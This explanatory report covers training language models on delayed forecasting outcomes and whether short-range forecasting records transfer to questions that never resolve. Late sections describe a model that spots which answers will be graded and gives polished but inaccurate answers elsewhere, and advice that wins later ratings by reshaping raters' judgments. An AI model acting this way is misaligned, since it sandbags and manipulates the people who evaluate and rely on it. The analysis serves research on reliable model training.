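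The post proposes the method but reports no experiments, and nobody appears to have published a test of it since. A developer could run a first test without waiting years by using past questions and opening an archive one month at a time, so that a whole chain of forecasts runs in an afternoon. The developer could train one copy of a model on the chain and another on immediate ratings, then compare both copies' first forecasts with what happened.

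## Training models on outcomes that arrive late

A developer can train a model on the scores its forecasts receive. Recursive forecasting would be one way to do this, but in experiments so far, developers have mostly scored each forecast directly against the outcome.

### From a score to a training signal

Suppose a laboratory has published its replication, and a developer wants to train a model on the question. The developer:

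1. picks a cutoff date before the result and hides everything newer from the model;
2. has the model work through the question several times, which gives several different forecasts because the model picks its words partly at random;
3. scores each forecast against the published result;
4. subtracts the group's average score from each score, then adjusts the model so that it is more likely to repeat the reasoning behind above-average forecasts and less likely to repeat the rest.

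In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a forecast's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The table shows the advantages of four forecasts when the reward is the negative Brier loss.

| Forecast | Advantage if the finding fails | Advantage if it replicates | Average if 30% of such findings replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |
| 30% | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 |
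| 40% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |

A failure reinforces the 20% forecast most, and a success reinforces the 50% forecast most. The 30% forecast scores best only on average, and its advantage is small compared with how much scores vary from one outcome to the next, so training takes thousands of questions.

### Why most developers don't wait

Suppose a training run makes 200 updates, and each update has to wait for the outcomes of the latest model's forecasts. With three-year replication questions, the run would take 600 years. With questions that resolve the next day, it would still take more than six months. Chandak and colleagues call this feedback loop too slow and instead train on an archive of questions that have already resolved. As in a backtest, the model makes its forecasts without being shown the outcomes.

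*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits for real outcomes before updating the model. Each day it collects about 2,000 questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a certain date. At 20:00 the model searches the web and forecasts events due to resolve the next day, and the system stores the model's reasoning. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, assigns the rewards and updates the model. Three open models improved in accuracy, probability scores and calibration over successive rounds.

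Answers can't leak into this training because they don't exist yet. But the method only works this quickly because the horizon is one day. The system doesn't score a question if its source hasn't published a valid outcome, which would bias the rewards if one answer tends to appear later than the other.

### Future-as-Label

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. They generated the questions from news articles published before a cutoff date. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later news and decided what had happened. Forecast horizons ranged from days to several weeks. The model being trained made four forecasts for each question, and the reward was the log score.

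They tested the result on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. To measure calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten groups and averaged the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events actually happened.

| Model | Brier loss, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier loss, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
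|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Training lowered the Brier loss by 27% on the Metaculus questions and by 19% on the generated questions. It also roughly halved the calibration error on the Metaculus questions. The trained model scored better than a model seven times its size on every measure.

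However, the starting point was very low, since the untrained model barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. Part of the gain may also come from learning that most of the events people ask about don't happen. In a later, larger dataset built the same way, 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes", and a constant forecast of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. If the first set of generated questions had a similar share, the trained model's 0.198 is only slightly better than a constant forecast. In the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that outcome rewards can teach a model to fall back on base rates in this way.

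The resolver isn't given the forecasts, so a persuasive answer can't affect its rulings. Turtel and colleagues conclude that the resolver's mistakes only add noise, but training still pulls the forecasts towards its rulings, as with any fallible judge.

All four authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generates this kind of training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released the dataset and the trained model, so others can check the result more easily.

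### An 8B model and its calibration elsewhere

Chandak and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and on their own OpenForesight questions, which ask for a name or a place. They prefer questions with many possible answers because a model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question is still right about half the time, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

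Their first two rewards both had problems. Rewarding only correct answers gave a model with worse probability scores than one that reports 0% every time. Rewarding only the Brier score for named answers led the model to answer "Unknown", with a probability near zero, about 40% of the time. Under that reward, an honest 5% guess earns only 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, so the model gains almost nothing by thinking of one. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for a correct answer. If the named answer has probability q of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward becomes

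q + q² − (p − q)².

The same 5% guess now earns 0.0525. The extra q doesn't depend on the reported probability, so reporting an honest probability still earns the highest expected score. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about fifteen times its size. Some larger models had higher accuracy. The trained model's forecasts about events up to 2028 also contradicted one another less, with a 44% improvement on a measure of the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting the contradictions.

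Training on news also improved the model's calibration on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which ask difficult questions from many academic subjects. This suggests that the model learned something general about when it is likely to be wrong. But all three tests have known answers, and most of their questions are short and clear, unlike the question of whether a research plan is sound.

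### Two proper scores can train different forecasters

Every strictly proper score has the same ideal forecast, so the choice of score wouldn't matter with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. A real training run stops while the model still makes mistakes, and the score affects which mistakes training corrects first.

If a model forecasts 5% for an event with a 1% chance and 54% for an event with a 50% chance, both forecasts are four percentage points too high, and each error adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier loss. Under the log score, the first error adds nearly eight times as much expected loss as the second (0.0247 against 0.0032). Training on the log score therefore puts more weight on getting rare events right than training on the Brier score does, even if the model's other forecasts suffer.

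Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the score. On 965 new questions, the untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.186. The versions trained on the Brier and log scores reached 0.165, clearly better than a constant forecast. The log version had the lower calibration error, 0.043 against 0.057. The Brier version was slightly better at giving higher probabilities to the events that happened. Its answers averaged 1,089 tokens (pieces of words), more than twice the log version's average. A third score, which puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%, gave a Brier loss of 0.173 and a calibration error of 0.095, the worst of the five.

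The difference in Brier loss between the Brier and log versions was only 0.0005, too small to justify choosing one score over the other. By the earlier formula, detecting it would take about 130,000 questions, even with the smaller of the two standard deviations. The main comparison also used one training run per score, so some differences are probably luck. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log runs three times, small differences in overall performance changed from run to run, but the Brier version's forecasts still contained more information about the outcomes, and the log version's still had less random variation. A developer who averages many forecasts might therefore prefer Brier, since averaging removes much of the random variation, while the log score may suit a user who acts on a single answer.

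### Agents that search before forecasting

The models in both Lightning Rod papers read articles that someone else had selected. But a good answer to the replication question might depend on finding an obscure pilot study. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for articles itself. For each of 1,028 resolved events, the model searched a dated news archive, read articles, ran calculations and gave probabilities. It did this at several dates before the outcome, which turned the 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks.

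They used the Brier score for several possible answers, which runs from 0 to 2. On 230 new events, training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.624), a much stronger model that had no special training. Training on one date per event lowered it only to 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, which is encouraging for questions that resolve slowly. However, forecasts about the same event share one outcome, so luck in that outcome affects all of them.

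To find out whether the model had become better at searching or at forecasting, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that each version had found and gave them to both versions.

| Who forecasts | No articles | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained model | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Finding better articles lowered the loss by about 0.015, and using them better lowered it by about 0.06. More than half of the second gain appeared even when the model had no articles, so much of what it learned was how confident to be in general. The improvement in searching was small but real, since two models from other developers also forecast better when given the articles the trained model had found.

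### Implementation details that undo a proper score

The standard version of GRPO has one more step, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This looks harmless, but it changes the best forecast. In the replication example, the four scores have a standard deviation of 0.079 if the finding fails and 0.146 if it replicates. Dividing by these makes failures count for almost twice as much as before relative to successes, and the forecast that training favours becomes

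(0.3/0.146) / (0.3/0.146 + 0.7/0.079) ≈ 19%,

although the true chance is 30%. Ye and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the spread of scores depends on the outcome. In their experiments, the extra step made both the Brier and log scores worse, mostly through overconfidence, while the model's favourite answer was right about as often as before. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Both Lightning Rod papers and Chandak and colleagues leave the division out.

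Clipping can cause a similar error. The log loss can be infinite, so developers need to limit it. One option is to replace the probability given to the actual outcome with 0.1% whenever it is lower. Ye and colleagues show that the score is then no longer proper. Suppose a model's estimate of an event's probability is 0.2%. Its expected loss is 0.0144 if it reports 0.2% and 0.0138 if it reports 0%, because the limit caps the loss if the event happens, while a report of 0% still has no loss if it doesn't. The same holds for any event with an estimated probability below about 0.27%, so training would teach the model to report 0% for such events, including rare disasters.

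The remedy is to limit the forecast itself before scoring it, as Turtel and colleagues do with limits of 0.1% and 99.9%. A forecast of 0% then counts as 0.1% whichever way the question resolves, so the model can't gain by exaggerating. The Brier score needs no limit, and Ye and colleagues used it for their main experiments.

### Rewarding the reasoning instead

Even a correctly implemented score can reward a lucky guess. For example, a careless 10% forecast scores better than a well-founded 30% forecast if the finding fails. Xu and colleagues also worry that when a reward depends on one known outcome, a model may learn to write reasoning that explains that outcome instead of reasoning from the evidence it had.

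In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined whether outcomes reveal flawed reasoning, using 150 attempts by leading AI agents at 30 live questions. The agents predicted the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors, such as overstated evidence, as when it didn't. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal flawed reasoning. With 30 questions, though, a moderate difference would be hard to detect, and some of the errors they counted may not matter much.

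In their alternative, a second model, GLM-5.2, grades the forecaster's work without using the outcome, so rewards are available immediately for any forecast horizon. It grades the forecaster's searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping on three criteria each. Each criterion is worth 0 to 2 points, and the reward is the share of available points earned. A fabricated fact or another serious violation makes the reward −1. The forecaster regularly writes a summary of its evidence and current probability and then clears its other notes, so GLM-5.2 can grade each stretch of work separately.

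Chai and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6, to write such summaries by imitating examples. They then trained it on the marks with GRPO and with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

| Version | Brier loss, 229 ForecastBench questions | Brier loss, 126 Polymarket questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Trained to write summaries | 0.192 | 0.162 |
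| Then trained on marks with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Then trained on marks with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |

PPO training produced a large improvement on ForecastBench, and the trained model beat several much bigger ones. The other gains from the marks are small enough to be luck, since detecting a gap of 0.015 takes between 150 and 350 questions. On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before any rubric training. For comparison, the market prices had a loss of 0.134.

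The main experiments don't include a copy of the model trained on outcomes, so they don't show whether marks or outcomes make the better reward. Training on thousands of questions averages out the luck in outcomes but not a judge's consistent errors. If GLM-5.2 gives too much credit for long lists of sources, more training will produce longer lists. When Chai and colleagues used the same rubric on a model that didn't write summaries, PPO raised its Polymarket loss from 0.221 to about 0.238.

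### Rating advice after its consequences

Most answers people want from a model aren't forecasts. The laboratory asked whether to start a two-year programme, and a probability can't fully answer that question. A developer could still delay the reward by asking the laboratory to rate the advice after seeing how it turned out.

Liang and colleagues trained their shopping assistants this way, with simulated customers and consequences. They also tested two assistants, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given in hindsight, with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, questioned an assistant about three products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the assistant again.

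At first, people rated the two assistants about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they knew the outcome, their rating of the assistant trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while their rating of the other was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second. No one spent their own money or took a television home, but real people made the choices, which partly answers the objection that the training experiment had no real shoppers.

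Liang and colleagues trained the second assistant only on shopping conversations, but it also did better than the original model on tests of made-up facts, flattery and privacy. The assistant trained on immediate ratings did worse than the original on most of these tests.

### Can advice win a later rating by manipulation?

A later rating depends on the judgment of the person giving it, which the advice may have changed. Suppose the model advises the laboratory to start the programme, arguing that even a failure would be worthwhile for the skills the team would gain. Two years later the programme has found nothing, but the researchers have come to believe the argument and rate the advice nine out of ten. Training on that rating rewards the model for changing what the researchers want. A longer delay doesn't help, because it gives the advice more time to influence them.

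Liang and colleagues partly answer this objection by withholding the conversation from the simulator that produces the consequences. An assistant can claim that a television has 8K resolution, but the claim doesn't alter what the simulated customer later finds. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the assistant can't get a better rating by causing them. This keeps the assistant from distorting the facts the rater sees, but not from shifting the rater's standards, because the rater has still read the advice. The shopping experiments couldn't detect such a shift, since each customer had a fixed requirement that no conversation could change.

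The laboratory could likewise fix its standards by writing down what would count as success before it asks for advice. Or it could have scientists who never saw the advice rate the consequences. Both protections have a drawback, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and a standard from two years ago may no longer be right.

A more ambitious remedy is to judge consequences before they happen. A model predicts what would follow from each option, and people whom the advice hasn't yet influenced choose the future they prefer. They would probably reject a future in which the laboratory is proud of a failed programme. But people may not understand a distant future well enough to judge it. They might instead judge it by whether the people in it seem satisfied, which would bring back the problem of manipulation. One response is to have people judge only the next year and leave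 the year after to the people they have become by then. That makes each judgement easier, but a small undetected influence in one year could affect all the later years.

### When an interim score becomes the target

Interim scores would make training on slow questions much faster. Market prices, for example, provide a new target every day. Xu and colleagues describe training on prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance. Prices are less noisy than outcomes but also less authoritative, because they include traders' mistakes and the effects of thin trading.

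A bias that is tolerable when comparing models is more serious in training. Suppose findings like the one in the example replicate 30% of the time, but the market usually prices them at 40%. If a model starts with a nearly correct forecast of 33%, training it to minimize the squared distance from the price moves its forecast to 40%. The developer sees steady progress because the model's average distance from the market shrinks, but the avoidable part of its real Brier loss grows from 0.0009 to 0.01. More data would only bring the forecast to 40% more reliably.

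The same training removes any information in the model's forecasts that the market doesn't already reflect. Distance from the crowd was a fairly good guide to skill in the Good Judgment data, but training moves a model toward the crowd until moving closer earns no more reward. Consistency scores and peer prediction carry similar risks when developers use them as rewards.

A developer can catch much of this by keeping some resolved questions out of training and regularly scoring the model on them. If the interim score keeps improving while the Brier loss on those questions rises, training should stop. The check is weaker for long horizons because most of the available questions will have resolved within months. If a market is accurate about the next month but badly wrong about the next decade, a model trained on its forecasts would learn the long-range errors too, and the check could miss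 them.

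## Whether a good record carries over to questions that never resolve

Resolved questions can show that a model forecasts the next few months well. People would like to infer from such a record that they can also trust the model on questions nobody can score. For example, the laboratory might know the model's average loss on a thousand past replications and then ask the model whether a proposed research programme rests on a sound idea.

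Some unscored questions will eventually resolve. The replication question resolves by the end of 2029, so if the laboratory trusted the model too much, it will find out, though perhaps too late to help. Other questions, such as whether a research agenda is sound, are not expected to get an agreed answer. For these, the only basis for trusting the model is an argument that they require the same skill that produced its good record.

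### The record on questions that resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the best systems on its live benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the startup Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events.

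The human forecasts all date from July 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. This is a fair objection to claiming that the systems equal the best human forecasting. The Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

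Another weakness, which matters more for questions that never resolve, is that forecasters on the market questions could see a recent market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, rescored 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50 and copying the price scores about 70.9. Those models had no search tools, so a system like Cassi's would probably lose fewer points without the price. But nobody runs an ordinary market on whether a research idea is sound, so a model that relies on prices would have to answer without one.

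The Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026 gives similar evidence. AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times, and the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours building it. Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the bots in all four of its published team comparisons, but the latest of these covers the second quarter of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. AI systems now seem to be about as good as skilled people at this kind of question.

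But the questions have short horizons. The Cup's horizon is four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most resolved ForecastBench questions are those with the shortest horizons. People's forecasting skill lasts somewhat longer. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

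### Conditional and causal questions

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses how quickly this success fades as questions become less conventional. It reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed partly to misunderstand what a conditional was. Researchers at the Institute thought that current models were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how the models compared with an average intelligent person. This is a second-hand account, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

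Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know about causes, as in the example of mask mandates and severe epidemics. To score causal forecasts directly, a grader would need to see the same world with and without the change. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) do this in *ForecastBench-Sim* with Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. They save a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report on it. Then they copy the saved game, make one change, such as adding 500 gold to a civilization's treasury, and play on to see what happens.

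All nine models in the main comparison made better forecasts when they were told about the change. The average gain was between 0.013 and 0.062, depending on the model and the change. But in a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier loss was 0.169 with no change and 0.360 when a civilization had switched its government to a republic, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The models may adjust in the right direction but not nearly far enough, which would explain both results, though the paper doesn't test this. Lee and colleagues describe these runs as demonstrations, too small to be a proper benchmark of causal forecasting.

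Randomized trials provide real causal questions that resolve. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized, and asked how large each effect would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended, and the models couldn't search the web. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the measured outcome.

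| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Zero effect every time | 0.040 |

Roughly 80% of the results fell inside the models' 80% intervals, so their ranges were also about right. This is the best evidence so far that AI models can answer causal questions, and a laboratory could use such forecasts to choose between experiments. But the questions were unusually well specified. Each came with a detailed plan for a study that someone had thought worth running, and forecasts were more accurate when the plan was longer. Vivalt's models generated 14,103 questions from the plans, but most had no matching result in the finished papers, and the main analysis included only 1,459. No trial addresses the laboratory's own causal question, whether starting the programme now would waste two years.

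Skill also varies by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news made their forecasts more accurate in some fields and less accurate in others, where the models gave too much weight to rumours or the latest events. An average over all subjects would hide these differences.

### When better models make worse long-range forecasts

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that forecasting skill does not always carry over from short horizons to long ones. If it did, the models that forecast best over a month would also forecast best over several years, even if all of them got worse, but in some cases the order reverses. The study had roughly 30 models give a range of possible values, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and correlated the accuracy of these ranges with each model's general capability on standard benchmarks.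 A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

| Data | Shortest horizon | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv games | +0.67 (30 turns) | −0.42 (210 turns) |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |

More capable models were better at spotting accelerating growth, and they raised their 90th percentiles to follow it. When the growth stopped, those values were far too high. Tests on simulated data supported this explanation. More capable models did worse on epidemics that grew exponentially and then collapsed (a correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance), but better on series that grew in a straight line before a similar fall (+0.61). More capable models therefore don't always make worse long-range forecasts. They do worse only when rapid growth later stops, as it did in the study's data on COVID-19, house prices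 and hyperinflation.

The Brier score on a yes-or-no question can miss a forecast that gives too much probability to extreme outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 measles cases a week, and two models both give a 90% chance that there will be more than 500 a week in five months. Cases fall to 100, so both models have a loss of 0.81. But one model's 90th percentile was 5,000 cases and the other's was five million. The continuous ranked probability score includes the error at every threshold, so it penalizes the second model more heavily at thresholds between 5,000 and five million. In the Freeciv games, more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions but worse continuous ranked probability scores on full ranges of outcomes. A good record on yes-or-no questions could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong model for planning hospital capacity.

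Most of these tests gave the models bare numbers and little time to reason, and some of the models are now old. In the Freeciv games, though, the reversal was stronger among models that reasoned at length. Naming the country and the start date removed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

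Newer models also lose their advantage at longer horizons. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast series of numbers from their past values alone. At short horizons, both models beat a simple rule that repeats the previous season's values. Neither beat it at medium or long horizons, where GPT-5.6 Sol was 7.1% and 4.9% worse, respectively. Describing the relevant events to the models helped a lot, but less as the horizon grew.

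Models with better scores on ForecastBench, which uses real-world questions, also tended to forecast simulated Freeciv games better 30 turns ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The correlation fell to 0.17 at 150 turns and rose again to 0.48 at 210. So a short-range record on real-world questions gives some information about long-range skill in a very different setting, but less than it gives about short-range skill there.

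Only forecasts by people are old enough to be checked against outcomes decades later. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored judgments that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders, even though the researchers had picked things that rarely change so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance. Few other old forecasts can add to this evidence because many, as Open Philanthropy notes, are too imprecise to score.

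### Short-run accuracy and the risk of catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which included the question about Nick Bostrom's verdict on AGI, gave the same 169 people both short-range and long-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares the forecasts with the outcomes, and the biggest surprises were about AI.

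| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' median was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

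Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

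Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI then solved one. Some experts see all these errors as one large correlated miss, which could happen to a good forecaster. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies doesn't work for AI. Either way, the error is the opposite of the one Merrill and colleagues found, in which models extrapolated growth too far, so no simple adjustment would correct both.

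The organizers also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to believe. The specialists put the long-run risk from AI much higher than the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, hardly changed either group's view. Accuracy on the resolved questions didn't show whose forecasts to believe, because it had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the risks by 2100.

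The correlations can't show that short-range skill fails to carry over to long-range questions, because they compare people's accuracy with their opinions about 2100, and no one knows which of those opinions are accurate. Suppose the right probability for some disaster is 5%. Two skilled forecasters say 4% and 6%, and two unskilled ones say 1% and 9%. The skilled pair are much closer to the truth, so their skill has carried over, but both pairs average 5%, so the correlation between skill and the size of the estimate is zero. The Institute compared the median risk estimates of people with different levels of accuracy, and in this example the medians would be equal too.

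The correlations are also hard to interpret because 38 questions give only a rough measure of accuracy, and the four AI results probably rose together. Suppose only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting differences in skill. A true correlation of 0.25 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.14 (0.25 × √0.3). The margin of error with 169 people is about 0.15, so a study of this size could easily miss that correlation.

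A strong correlation wouldn't have proved that skill carries over either. Someone who expected rapid AI progress in 2022 would have scored better on the AI questions and would probably also have worried more about AI in 2100. The same belief would explain both, and being right about benchmarks wouldn't make that person right about catastrophe. When more questions resolve in 2030, researchers will be able to compare accuracy over three years directly with accuracy over eight.

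### Training on easy questions, then asking hard ones

Some methods for getting truthful answers from AI models rely on this kind of transfer. In easy-to-hard generalization, developers train a model, or a tool that reads its internal state, on easy questions with known answers and hope it will also be right on harder ones. In unsupervised elicitation, they work without known answers by looking for a pattern inside the model that behaves as truth should, such as one that gives a claim and its negation opposite values.

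In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches under conditions that would probably arise in real use. One test mixed school mathematics problems, which have right answers, with political claims, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims middling scores, but many methods were at least as confident about the political claims. One method, which repeatedly fed the model's own answers back to it as examples, ended up marking every politically liberal claim as correct.

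The researchers also added features unrelated to the truth, such as flattery or unusual punctuation, and several methods picked up those features instead. In a third test, the methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. The unsupervised methods did badly even with the balanced set, partly because they responded to features such as answer length. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on all three tests.

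The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards, and they judged each claim without reasoning first. Mixing mathematics with politics is also artificial, since some methods just learned to tell the two subjects apart. Even so, the results are a reason to worry that a model could be well calibrated on every question that resolves and still be far too confident about whether a research agenda is sound. Brier scores would not reveal this overconfidence, because they can only be computed for questions with known outcomes.

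### Models that can tell which answers will be graded

A model might also have the ability to answer the harder questions and not use it. In the example from Arun's post on recursive forecasting, the developer graded answers to longer-range questions on how good they looked, so the model gives polished but inaccurate ones. It gets even intermediate events wrong, though its short-range record suggests it could have predicted them.

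Suppose that reading the original study lowers a model's expected Brier loss by 0.04, and that the model treats the extra work as equivalent to a loss of 0.002. It then gains from reading only if the chance of a grade is above 5% (0.002 / 0.04). If the developer grades a random 10% of all answers and the model can't predict which, reading is always worthwhile. But suppose graded questions name a source and a date, and the model uses this pattern to estimate that a question about the soundness of a research plan has a 1% chance of a grade. The expected gain from reading is then only 0.0004, so the model does better by writing something that merely sounds careful.

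This makes questions that never resolve especially vulnerable, because they are easy to recognize. A developer can hide which of two election forecasts it will score, but can't easily disguise "Is this research agenda sound?" as a question that can be settled by checking an official database.

A model doesn't have to calculate any of this for the pattern to appear. Training could strengthen careful habits only on questions that look like the graded ones. But a model that has learned to check base rates and look for opposing evidence may instead do so everywhere, because one general habit can be easier to learn than a rule about when to use it. Chandak and colleagues saw improved calibration outside forecasting, which fits this second possibility better. The incentive argument shows what could go wrong, but Arun's example is fictional, and nobody has measured how often real models behave this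 way.

### How far outcomes reach

The history of science gives some reason to hope that a good record carries over. Scientists regularly discover things that nobody could check in advance, in large part by seeing which ideas predict experiments or lead to machines that work. Many judgments that look uncheckable are also only hard to check now. A strategy memo is hard to grade on the day someone writes it, but six months later some of its predictions have come true or failed. Investors even reward good ideas before the results arrive, because they expect to profit later. On this view, scoring a modest number of claims could expose errors in a much larger body of reasoning, since someone whose general ideas are wrong will keep making bad predictions.

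On the opposing view, the judgments with the greatest consequences are the least likely to get such feedback. Two years of work may not show whether a plan for making AI safe rests on a sound idea. A plan to prevent a catastrophe may get only one decisive test, when it is too late to revise the plan. Checking ideas against outcomes improves science most when failures do little damage and researchers can try again. Where results are slow or ambiguous, researchers have often learned to produce what reviewers reward, and many of the findings that SCORE tested didn't replicate. People also make progress in mathematics and philosophy without experiments, which suggests that good judgment needs more than a record of predictions. Many researchers share inconvenient results because they care about the answer, and a model trained only to score well may lack that motive.

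How far a good record carries over to a question that never resolves depends on how closely that question is tied to claims that can be proved wrong. If a laboratory's research programme rests on a bad idea, several of its early experiments will probably disappoint, so a model that has predicted those experiments well deserves some trust about the idea. A judgment about whether the programme is worth more than a completely different one is much less closely tied to anything the laboratory will observe.

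### A test that hides which questions will resolve

A developer could measure how well skill carries over by training a model on some kinds of question and testing it on others, while concealing which answers it will grade. It would:

1. Collect ordinary, conditional and causal questions, along with judgments about research ideas, at horizons from a week to several years, and write them all in the same style.
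2. Arrange for a random few of the expensive questions to resolve. For example, it could pay for trials, or fund a random sample of research ideas and have scientists who never saw the forecasts assess the results.
3. Train the model only on ordinary questions that resolve within a month, and tell it truthfully that it will score some answers of every kind.
4. Record forecasts from the model before and after training, seal them until each question resolves, and compare the losses separately for each horizon and type of question.

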